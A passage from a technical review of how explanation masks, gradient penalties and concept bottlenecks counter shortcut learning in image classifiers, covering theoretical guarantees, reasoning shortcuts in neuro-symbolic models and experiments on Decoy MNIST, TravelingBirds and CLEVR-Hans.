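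The first sum compares a visual mask $A^v$ with the concept module's attribution map $\hat e^h$. The second compares marks on table entries, $A^s$, with the reasoning module's attributions $\hat e^g$. If the annotator states which concepts are relevant, $r$ is the mean squared difference between marks and attributions. If the annotator states which are irrelevant, $r$ is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with the concept predictions $\hat z$ in place of pixels:

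$$\sum_i\sum_d\Big(A^s_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\hat z_{id}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{ik}\Big)^2 .$$

The two-feature model applies if $x_1$ stands for the shapes in the scene and $x_2$ for "the cube is grey". The calculation is the same, including the weak penalty on undecided predictions, but the marked feature now means the same thing in every picture. An annotator can state a rule such as "never use colour" once and apply it to one picture, a class or the whole dataset.

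A badly chosen rule can still remove evidence that the model needs. A ban on all colours would do so here, because another class in this dataset consists of a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. Stammer and colleagues tested a rule that forbids only grey, which is possible because each colour has its own entry in the table.

This precision depends on accurate concepts. Stammer and colleagues took a concept module trained on an earlier dataset of similar scenes, assumed that its predictions were nearly perfect, and corrected only the reasoning module. If the concept module inferred shape from colour, colour could still affect the answer through the "cube" entry despite a penalty on the "grey" entry. Penalties on a trained network's internal directions extend the idea to models without a table of concepts, but someone must first find a direction that corresponds to the shortcut.

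### Which shortcuts each objective can express

The main limit of masks is that they depend on the shortcut being separable, meaning that it occupies different input features from the true evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by giving the same pictures a coloured patch, a predictive background or a colour cast over the whole image. A mask around the object removes the patch and the background completely. It removes the colour cast from the background but not from the object, whether the mask enters as a penalty or as an altered copy. Concept objectives do not have this limit, but someone must choose the concepts in advance.

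| Objective | What the annotator supplies | Shortcuts it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalties (Ross and colleagues, Simpson and colleagues, Ghitu and colleagues) | Masks of irrelevant features, on some or all examples | Separable ones, including any that nobody has identified but the mask covers |
| Alignment with a mask (Ying and colleagues) | A mask of the relevant region, accurate enough to serve as a target | Separable ones |
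| CDEP (Rieger and colleagues) | Groups of features and the importance each should have, by hand or by rule | Separable ones, and some overlapping ones, such as colour that single pixels reveal |
| Foreground-only copies (Ying and colleagues) | A mask that keeps all the evidence, and a fill value | Separable ones |
| Low confidence without the foreground (Ying and colleagues) | A mask that removes all the evidence, including the outline | Separable ones |
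| Activation matching (Viviano and colleagues) | A mask, and a way to scramble what lies outside it | Separable ones that the scrambling destroys |
| Avg-Ex, PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex (Heo and colleagues) | A mask of irrelevant features, and a size for the perturbations | Separable ones that the perturbations are large enough to change |
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | A list of concepts, and labels for them by example or by class | No explicit exclusions; blocks shortcuts that neither predict the concepts nor leak through them |
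| Multitask training without a bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | The same concept labels | None explicitly; the answer can bypass the concepts |
| Penalty on concepts (Stammer and colleagues) | Labels to train the concept module, and a rule about which concepts matter | Any shortcut with its own concept, even on the same pixels as the evidence |

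## What theory says supervision of reasons can guarantee

Training with an objective that can express a shortcut may not stop the model from using that shortcut. The model may satisfy a penalty on the annotated pictures and still use the lake on others. A few theorems address what such supervision does guarantee, but each holds in a much simpler setting than a deep network trained on photographs.

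### Fewer labels on the training distribution

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a constraint on the model. The learner starts with a set $\mathcal H$ of candidate models, such as all linear classifiers with bounded weights. For each candidate $h$ and input $x$, a loss $\phi(h,x)\ge 0$ measures how badly the model's explanation violates the annotator's requirement. For a mask, $\phi$ could be the size of the input gradient on the background. Let $\phi(h,\mathcal D)$ be its average over the training distribution $\mathcal D$. The candidates with an average violation of at most $\tau$ form a smaller set,

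$$\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau}=\{h\in\mathcal H:\phi(h,\mathcal D)\le\tau\}.$$

With fewer candidates, the learner is less likely to pick one that fits the training labels by luck. Rademacher complexity, written $R_n(\mathcal H)$, measures this risk as how well the best-fitting candidate can match $n$ random labels on average. Suppose annotators label $n$ examples and explain $k$ examples. The learner then picks the candidate $h$ with the lowest training error among those whose average violation on the $k$ explained examples is at most $\tau$. Write $e(\tau)$ for the lowest error on $\mathcal D$ of any candidate in $\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

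$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal D}(h)\le e(\tau-\varepsilon_k)+2R_n(\mathcal H_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k})+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \varepsilon_k=2R_k(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The first term is the lowest error of any candidate that meets a slightly stricter constraint. The second is the complexity of a set slightly larger than the one the constraint defines. The slack $\varepsilon_k$ arises because the learner has only $k$ explanations, and it depends on the complexity of $\mathcal G$, the set of violation functions $\phi(h,\cdot)$. Without explanations, the bound has the same form but uses all of $\mathcal H$ and its best member $h^*$.

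For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the second term shrinks. They assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and that an annotator gives the direction of the correct weights to within an angle $\tau$. In high dimensions, this multiplies the bound on complexity by about $\sin\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ radians (about six degrees) and $d=1000$, the factor is 0.10. Because complexity falls with the square root of $n$, a hundredth of the labels is then enough to reach the same bound. But an annotator who knows the direction that precisely already knows most of the answer. A mask that forces the weights on 900 of the 1,000 features to zero supplies less information. It multiplies the standard bound for linear models by $\sqrt{0.1}$, so a tenth of the labels is enough. These are comparisons of upper bounds, so the actual reduction in error could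 be smaller or larger.

The constraint raises the lowest achievable error on the training distribution if the best model there violates it, which it usually does when the shortcut is useful. In Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training pictures. If plumage alone gave 90%, excluding the background would raise the lowest achievable error from 5% or less to 10%. Pukdee and colleagues define the goodness of a constraint as the reduction in complexity minus this increase in error. As labels accumulate, the complexities with and without the constraint both approach zero, and only the increase in error remains. By this measure, a constraint against a useful shortcut does net harm once labels are plentiful.

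On the balanced test set, however, the background model is right only half the time, and the plumage model would still be right on 90% if the birds look the same. The theorem cannot register this gain, because the labels, the explanations and the error all refer to the same distribution $\mathcal D$. Extending it to a shifted distribution $\mathcal D'$ takes two more premises. The model must ignore the masked features on every input, and the relevant features $x_R$ must have the same joint distribution with the label $y$ in both settings. Its predictions then depend only on $x_R$, so

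$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal D'}(h)=\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal D}(h),$$

and the bound carries over.

Both premises can fail. If the new photographs show birds in winter plumage, the relevant features have changed too. And a model with a small average violation can still rely on the background in some pictures. Waterbirds on land, the pictures that matter most under the shift, are only 1.2% of the training set, so a model could violate the constraint on all of them with little effect on the average.

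Masks pose a further difficulty because a mask on one photograph doesn't define the constraint for the next. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if constraints at different inputs are unrelated, explanations for $k$ inputs provide no information about the rest. For a penalty on image backgrounds, they assume that some learnable function, such as a two-layer network, approximates the constraint violation well. Under this assumption, simpler constraints need fewer explained examples.

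### Zero gradients between the training points

A gradient penalty applies at the annotated examples, and a model can satisfy it there while using the background. The two-feature waterbird model shows how. Replace its logit $x_1+2x_2$ with

$$z=x_1+2\left(x_2-\frac{\sin(2\pi x_2)}{2\pi}\right).$$

The derivative with respect to the water feature is $2(1-\cos 2\pi x_2)$. It is zero at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$, the only values in the training pictures, so any penalty on that gradient is zero. But adding water still raises the logit by 2, which raises the waterbird's probability from 0.55 to 0.90.

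Smoothing rules this out. If the slope along $x_2$ can change at a rate of at most $L$, a function that is flat at 0 and at 1 can differ between them by at most $L/4$. To guarantee that water changes the logit by less than 0.1, $L$ must therefore be below 0.4, whereas the slope of the function above changes at a rate of up to about 12.6. If the smoothing applies to every feature, it also prevents the model from responding sharply to plumage.

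Heo and colleagues make a more general argument of this kind with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Their functions have two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut, and the covariance between two function values is

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far input $i$ must move before the function changes much. Each $\theta_i^{-2}$ has a Gamma prior with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ favours smooth functions. They fit the process to the training labels and also require the derivative along the shortcut to be zero at every training point. Their Theorem 1 then gives, for a change of $\delta$ in the shortcut,

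$$f(x+[0,\delta]^\top)-f(x)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and omits constants. The way to make the right-hand side small is to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which means strong smoothing.

The proof has gaps because it assumes that $x$ is far from every training point compared with $\delta$, and it multiplies inequalities by data-dependent coefficients without checking their signs. The theorem is therefore better as evidence that smoothness matters than as a strict lower bound on the variation. Heo and colleagues also analyse two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. A unit that is inactive at a training point contributes nothing to the gradient there, but changing the background can activate it. The possible change in the output grows with the squared size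 of the weights, so weight decay acts as the smoothing here.

Robust training perturbs the masked features and asks for the same label, so it tests the model away from the training points. Call an input covered if the trained model has a loss below a small threshold there. Let $C$ be the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. Theorem 2 states that

$$\big|f(x+[0,\delta]^\top)-f(x)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

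where $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to the nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest function value. The argument is that the function has a limited slope and, from any input, only a distance of at most $C$ to a point where the loss is low. Better coverage lowers the bound without any extra smoothing. In the sine example, a perturbation of size 1 takes the water feature from 1 to 0 and exposes the drop of 2 in the logit that the gradient misses. A perturbation of 0.1 would miss it too, because it changes the logit by only about 0.01.

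### Many irrelevant features

In a photograph, the background is thousands of pixels, and random perturbation copes badly with that. Heo and colleagues show why with a linear regression. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the target $y$ exactly, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. By their Proposition 1, the fitted weights are

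$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{each irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}.$$

With $K=10$ and $D=10$, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.5, and the irrelevant features share the other 0.5. With $D=990$, the relevant feature's weight is 0.01, and the irrelevant features together have 0.99. The weight shifts because independent noise averages out. The mean of 990 noisy copies of $y$ has a variance of $1/990$, while the relevant feature has a variance of $1/10$, and regression gives more weight to the more precise source.

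Heo and colleagues use this result to argue for adding a gradient penalty to robust training. In this linear model, though, a gradient penalty has the same weakness. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$ to the expected squared error, summed over the irrelevant features, and a squared gradient penalty of weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\sum_d w_d^2$. A model can keep either term small by spreading its reliance over many pixels. Restoring the relevant weight to 0.5 at $D=990$ takes $\sigma^2$ or $\lambda$ equal to 99. This proposition doesn't explain any practical advantage of combining the two methods.

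The independence of the noise across features matters more here. If training instead adds the same random number to all the irrelevant features of an example, averaging removes none of the noise, and the relevant weight is $K/(K+1)=0.91$ however many irrelevant features there are. A search for the worst perturbation could also move all the irrelevant features in the same direction. In a deep network with many masked pixels, however, that search can miss the worst case, which is the difficulty Heo and colleagues have in mind.

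### What a linear bottleneck gains from concept labels

For concepts, the available result is about the number of examples. Koh and colleagues compare an independent bottleneck, which learns the concepts from the input and the answer from the true concepts, with a standard regression from input to answer. The data follow

$$C=XB+\epsilon_1,\qquad Y=Cb+\epsilon_2,$$

where the input $X$ is Gaussian with $d$ independent dimensions of equal variance, $C$ holds $k$ concepts, and the noise has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the answer. They also assume that $\|b\|=1$ and $B^\top B=I$, so the concepts are separate directions in the input. The excess error is a model's mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples $n$ grows,

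$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_C^2+(k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is $(0.1+0.01)/1.1=0.1$. The standard model estimates 1,000 coefficients from an answer with total noise 1.1, so its excess error is about $1100/n$. In the bottleneck, only the concept noise affects the 1,000-dimensional step, and it contributes $100/n$. The answer noise affects only the ten coefficients of the second step, which contribute at most $10/n$.

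The quality of the concept labels matters more here than the number of concepts. Using a single concept would lower the ratio only to 0.09, while concept labels as noisy as the answer would raise it to about 0.5.

The formula omits the cost of concept labels. Koh and colleagues fit the two steps on separate datasets to simplify the analysis, so with $n$ examples in each, the bottleneck uses $20n$ concept answers and $n$ labels. The standard model needs about $10n$ labels to match it. If the cost of images is negligible, the bottleneck is cheaper only when a concept answer costs less than 0.45 of a label. Using the same examples for both steps would raise this break-even price to 0.9, provided the ratio stayed at 0.1. Koh and colleagues also note that concept labels are attractive when new examples are expensive, as when each one requires an invasive medical procedure.

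This model contains no shortcut. With enough data, the bottleneck and the standard regression both converge to the same function, $XBb$, so they would respond to any shift in the same way. The result therefore supports a claim about efficiency but not about robustness. Robustness depends on the choice of concepts, and Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set to help.

### When correct answers leave the concepts open

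Correct answers do not guarantee that a network has learned the right concepts, so concept labels can still be needed. Neuro-symbolic predictors often rely on correct answers alone to teach the concepts. In these systems, a network predicts the concepts and a fixed logical rule, written by people, computes the answer from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how the network can learn the wrong concepts. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian gives the right answer on every training picture. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road.

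This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. It need not involve a misleading input feature, because the network may detect the pedestrian and still assign it to the wrong concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that such a predictor does well on familiar data but can fail under distribution shift, as in the ambulance example.

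More labelled answers don't solve the problem. Let $\beta$ be the rule, $g$ a true combination of concepts and $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports for it. The answers are all correct if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)$$

for every combination in the training data. If two combinations share an answer, some $\alpha$ other than the identity satisfies this equation, even with unlimited, noise-free data that include every combination. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) accordingly shows that labels alone cannot identify the correct concepts in general. Its examples include a model that can also reconstruct its input and still has the wrong concepts.

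Marconato and colleagues count the valid mappings when $M$ combinations share an answer. If the network can learn any mapping, each combination can map to any of the $M$, which gives $M^M$ valid mappings for that answer. In the car example, three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop", so there are $3^3=27$ valid mappings, of which one is correct. For the XOR of two binary digits, which is 1 when exactly one digit is 1, each answer has two combinations, so there are $2^2\cdot2^2=16$ valid mappings, of which 15 are reasoning shortcuts.

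The same count shows how much concept labelling is needed. Labelling the concepts for one XOR combination fixes where that combination maps, which halves the valid mappings from 16 to 8. Labelling a second and a third leaves 4 and then 2, and only labelling the fourth leaves a single mapping. For the car, the annotator must label all three "stop" combinations. This assumes that the network can learn to recognise a combination from a few labelled pictures of it. Even so, the number of combinations doubles with each binary concept, so ten concepts have 1,024.

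Restricting the network can avoid most of this work. If it must read the two XOR digits separately with the same function, only one reasoning shortcut remains, which swaps 0 and 1, and one labelled digit rules it out. If the answer is the sum of the two digits instead of their XOR, no concept labels are needed, because $0+0$ and $1+1$ now have different answers. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to the digits 0 to 9. A sum of 10 is compatible with nine ordered pairs of digits, and one labelled image per digit, ten in all, is enough to resolve the ambiguity. A bird photograph does not divide as neatly into one input per attribute, so bird concepts may need more labels.

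An engineer can sometimes find the ambiguity before paying for labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the only rule is that two digits between 0 and 3 must sum to 3, for example, a network can read every digit $c$ as $3-c$ and still satisfy it. Where the ambiguity remains, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a predictor should spread its probability evenly over the concept assignments that the data cannot distinguish. Many current systems predict each concept independently, so they commit to one assignment without evidence. A predictor that stayed uncertain would show annotators which concepts to label.

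Marconato and colleagues give a guarantee for the case where only the correct mapping remains valid. Any model that fits the answers as well as possible then has the right concepts, provided that mixing two combinations with different answers always makes the model less certain of its answer. The guarantee covers only combinations that occur in training, and it weakens when the fit is imperfect. For a network that reads $k$ inputs separately, with a suitable rule, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error to the power $1/k$. With two digits, an answer error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 10%.

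Labelling every concept on every training example removes reasoning shortcuts on those examples, but not ordinary shortcuts. A network that infers "white neck" from the water counts as correct in this theory if it matches every concept label, because its mapping is the identity on the training data.

### Where deep networks break the assumptions

Several of these results assume that the same input coordinates are irrelevant in every example. In photographs, the same pixel can show the lake in one picture and the bird in another, so no single set of weights should be zero. Heo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Smoothing the function only along the shortcut would avoid the trade-off in their Theorem 1, but deep networks can only be smoothed overall, for example with weight decay, and not separately for each feature.

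The label savings also depend on how tightly the constraint restricts the model. For two-layer networks, Pukdee and colleagues require the input gradient to stay within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. With $m$ hidden units and total output weight at most $B$, their bound improves on the standard one only if $\tau<2B/(3m)$, which is about 0.067 for $B=100$ and $m=1000$. An annotator would have to know the reference gradient to supply this constraint, whereas a mask specifies only where the gradient should be zero.

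The bottleneck formula requires many more examples than input dimensions. Koh and colleagues' bird models take colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 input values each, but the dataset has only 11,788 photographs. A least-squares regression on those pixels would have no unique solution. Their networks are nonlinear and start from features learned on another dataset, so the ratio of 0.1 can't be used to predict their results.

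Training also departs from the theory. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem concerns the model with the lowest training error that satisfies the constraint, and they note that minimising a penalised loss does not generally find it in non-convex models such as deep networks. The reasoning-shortcut results describe the best-fitting models and treat them all as equally available. Gradient descent may reach some of them far more often than others, depending on the architecture and the starting weights, so the 15 wrong mappings for XOR do not mean that a trained network has a 15 in 16 chance of learning one.

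## Experiments with planted visual shortcuts

Theory does not predict how a trained network will behave, so researchers test supervision by planting a shortcut. Doing so lets them know which evidence the network should use, break the shortcut's link with the label at test time, and often train the same network without the shortcut for comparison. How much supervision helps in these experiments depends largely on whether the shortcut is a patch away from the object, the whole background, or a property of the object itself.

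### Patches away from the object

Ross and colleagues began with five-by-five images in which each pixel had one of four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have three different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image correctly, but their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. A penalty on input gradients in the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths, it used both rules, so a penalty can weaken a shortcut without removing it.

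Ross and colleagues' Iris-Cancer dataset has 100 rows, each joining 30 measurements of a breast tumour to four measurements of an iris flower. One species of iris always goes with one diagnosis. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits, but 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test rows. After training with a penalty on those columns, it was almost equally accurate with and without them. This is an easy case because the same four columns are irrelevant in every row, so deleting them before training would have worked too.

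Later papers adopted Decoy MNIST as a test. It modifies MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a four-by-four-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In training, the square's brightness is $255-25y$ for the digit $y$, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a dark one. In the test images, the brightness is random. A small fully connected network reached 96% test accuracy on plain digits. With decoys, it scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising the input gradient on the squares brought test accuracy back to the level for plain digits.

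Ross and colleagues also removed the decoy's influence without masks. They trained one network normally, found the features with the largest gradients, and trained a second network with a penalty on those features. The second network matched the accuracy for plain digits. This worked because the first network relied heavily on the planted shortcut. If it had relied on the digit's strokes, the procedure would have suppressed the right evidence, so a person still has to choose between the two networks. When Ross and colleagues repeated the procedure several times, some later networks used the squares again.

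#### Six uses of the same masks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods on Decoy MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with the same grey squares added. Four penalise attribution on the square, computed from input gradients, Grad-CAM (a coarse heat map from a late layer), influence functions (which involve second derivatives) or contextual decomposition, as in CDEP. The fifth, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the digit or garment. The sixth adds counterexamples, copies of the training images with the square's pixels randomised.

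The last column of the table comes from a control in which the masks marked an arbitrary rectangle that touched neither the object nor the decoy. Such a mask contains no useful information, so it should not change accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy, digits | Test accuracy, clothing | Change from labels only with arbitrary masks (digits, clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
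| Decoys, labels only | 78.9% | 58.3% | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3, +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2, +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1, −37.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8, +12.2 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1, −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3, −1.2 |

On digits, every method recovers most of the lost accuracy. On clothing pictures the results differ more, with the plain input-gradient penalty doing best and HINT not helping. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding attention to the right region isn't enough to overcome the decoy. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) supports this, reporting that adding the input-gradient penalty to HINT raised its accuracy on clothing from 58.2% to 89.4%, the same as the penalty alone. On digits the combination reached only 94.4%, worse than either method by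 itself.

On digits, CDEP gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with the arbitrary masks used as a control, so nearly all of its improvement came from something other than the information in the mask. The influence-function penalty was far less accurate with a wrong mask than training with no masks. Only the input-gradient penalty and the counterexamples did well with correct masks on both datasets and stayed close to the accuracy of training without masks when the masks were arbitrary.

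When masks covered only the top half of the square, the input-gradient penalty still gained 19.6 points on digits, compared with 19.9 with full masks. Counterexamples gained only 6.7 points instead of 20, because their copies kept the bottom half of the square, which was enough to predict the label.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the decoy area each attribution method highlighted. After training with the input-gradient penalty on digits, input gradients highlighted none of it. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image, still highlighted 32%, down from 60% after ordinary training. HINT raised test accuracy on digits by almost 18 points, but the share of the decoy area highlighted by Grad-CAM also rose, from 39% to 47%. Attribution maps are therefore a poor guide to how much these networks still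 depend on the square, and accuracy on the shifted test is better evidence.

Four of the six methods also recovered the lost accuracy when Friedrich and colleagues switched supervision on only after 50 passes through the data, when the network had already learned the shortcut. CDEP and the influence-function penalty did not. None of the six improved test accuracy on ISIC19, a set of skin photographs in which coloured patches occur naturally beside some lesions. A network trained the ordinary way already scored 88.4% there on photographs without the patches, so the patches may not have reduced accuracy much.

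#### A decoy that moves

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so blacking out all four corners would also remove Decoy MNIST's squares. Heo and colleagues rule this out with a harder version that places each digit beside a coloured panel that reveals its label. The digit and panel swap positions at random, so the same pixels show the decoy in one image and the digit in another. Ordinary training did only slightly better than guessing on this version. The gradient penalty and the two robust-training methods, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, each improved on that by similar amounts. Combining the penalty with either robust-training method worked far better than any of the three alone.

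This seems to be because the methods fail in different ways. The gradient penalty reduced the network's response to the decoy, but also its response to the digit, probably because it made the whole function too smooth. IBP-Ex strengthened the network's response to the digit but did not fully remove its response to the decoy.

The name "Decoy MNIST" covers several datasets, and accuracies on them are not comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each corner of the image, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Fine-tuning with masks on 0.4% of the training images brought accuracy to within 1.7 points of the original. Accuracy also depends on the network. Friedrich and colleagues' convolutional network kept 78.9% accuracy with nearly the same decoys that reduced Ross and colleagues' fully connected network to 55%.

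### Backgrounds

A background can still be separated from the object, but it fills most of the picture and is much more detailed than a grey square. The best-known experiment of this kind tests concepts instead of masks. Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto scenes from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by location type. In training, each of the 200 species has its own type of location. For example, all the black-billed cuckoos might be on forest paths. At test time the pairings are shuffled, so the cuckoos might all be in coffee shops.

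| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The bottlenecks are 2 to 7 points worse than the standard network on the original photographs and 13 to 15 points better on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change, though they still misclassify almost half of the birds there. The joint bottleneck is clearly more accurate than the independent one on the original photographs, but no more accurate on TravelingBirds. Some of its advantage may come from leaked background information, which stops being useful when the backgrounds change.

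Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts, so that "black wing" appears against many types of background in training. The explanation is plausible, but the background is still informative. Each type of location belongs to one species, and all training pictures of a species have the same concept labels, so a network that recognised the location could predict all 112 concepts perfectly. To predict "black wing" from the background, however, it would have to memorise every type of location where a black-winged species appears, instead of learning what a black wing looks like. The bottleneck therefore makes the shortcut harder to learn than the bird's visible features, but doesn't rule it out.

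The concept errors suggest that the networks learned some of the shortcut anyway. An error of 0.07 means that about eight of the 112 attributes are wrong for each bird, compared with three or four on the original photographs. Pasting birds onto new scenes could account for part of the increase, since a cut-out bird may be harder to recognise.

The experiment lacks two comparisons. The first is with Koh and colleagues' multitask network, which learns from the same concept labels without a bottleneck and had the lowest species error on the original photographs (0.162). They do not report its error on TravelingBirds, so the gain could come from the bottleneck or from the concept labels alone. The second is with a mask baseline. Building the dataset required a mask for every bird, and using those masks to remove the background in training and testing would have eliminated this shortcut.

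#### Which concepts, and what else gets through

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests Koh and colleagues' warning that not every set of concepts will help, using images of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. The paper's full concept list includes properties of both the bird and the background, which makes it easy for the model to use the background as a shortcut. Retraining a linear bottleneck on the bird concepts alone raised worst-group performance by 13.3 and 13.1 points in two comparisons, and overall accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 points. Retraining on the background concepts alone lowered worst-group performance by 11.1 and 7.5 points, while accuracy on the groups that dominate training barely changed.

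Deleting the background concepts from a trained model was less successful. In the paper's other bottleneck, which is nonlinear, the deletion raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 points but lowered it by 53.2 points on waterbirds over water and by 23.2 points on waterbirds over land. Much of the model's evidence for "waterbird" had apparently come from the background, and without retraining, too little evidence remained to recognise one.

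Shortcuts can also bypass the concepts. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector computed from the image instead of a single number, so the vector can hold information that the concept labels lack. Designers want this because it can improve accuracy when concepts are missing. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a concept embedding model with only a quarter of the bird concepts available was 74.4% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, compared with 56.5% for a plain bottleneck.

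The extra information can do harm under a shift. If a person corrects "red eye" from no to yes, the model switches to its "yes" vector for red eye, but that vector was computed from the same image and still contains information about the misleading background. In a plain bottleneck, by contrast, the correction replaces the whole entry. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this harm leakage poisoning and propose a model that relies less on the image-specific part of each vector when it is uncertain about the concept.

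On TravelingBirds with an incomplete set of concepts, their model was more accurate than the alternatives after the backgrounds changed. With every concept corrected, its accuracy was more than 10 points higher than that of a concept embedding model designed to benefit from corrections. With the full set of concepts and no corrections, another model, which uses the same fixed vectors for every image, did best. Blocking other information helps under this shift when the concepts are sufficient for the task, but it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy when they are not.

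Other reported gains on this dataset are harder to interpret. In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) score how well an image, a set of concepts and a species fit together. They reach 58.4% accuracy, compared with 50.4% to 51.8% for Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks. But they copied the older figures, which come from a different underlying network, so the new method may not explain the whole gain. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) also reports the highest accuracy among the methods it compares, and attributes it to a training step that makes each concept's representation more consistent between pictures.

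A bottleneck can be fragile even when nobody has planted a shortcut in its training data. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) replaces the backgrounds of CUB photographs with coloured noise at test time but leaves the birds intact. A plain bottleneck's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 30.1%, and a concept embedding model's from 80.4% to 40.2%. The paper's own method, which matches image features to descriptions of the concepts, fell only from 89.9% to 82.0%. The two models with large drops may have relied on natural backgrounds, or the noise may have disrupted their processing of the bird. The comparison doesn't include a standard network, so it doesn't show whether bottlenecks are more or less fragile than networks trained in the ordinary way.

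### Colours and materials of the object itself

The simplest shortcut of this kind is the colour in ColorMNIST, where each digit class has its own colour in training and no mask can separate the colour from the digit. Stammer and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 23% on the test images. It classified one test image of a 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. The Grad-CAM map for that image highlighted the digit, the region a person would want the network to use.

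Rieger and colleagues tested three penalties on this kind of data. CDEP's penalty on single pixels reduced the use of colour, but the input-gradient penalty and a related method called expected gradients did not. Even with CDEP, accuracy was only 31% when the colours were inverted at test time.

#### Masks and concepts on CLEVR-Hans

Stammer and colleagues' experiment with CLEVR-Hans, their dataset of geometric scenes, comes closest to directly comparing masks with concepts. The three-class version, CLEVR-Hans3, has 3,000 training images per class and planted shortcuts in two of the classes. One class has a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training. Another has a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class has no planted shortcut. The test images vary the large cube's colour and the sphere's material.

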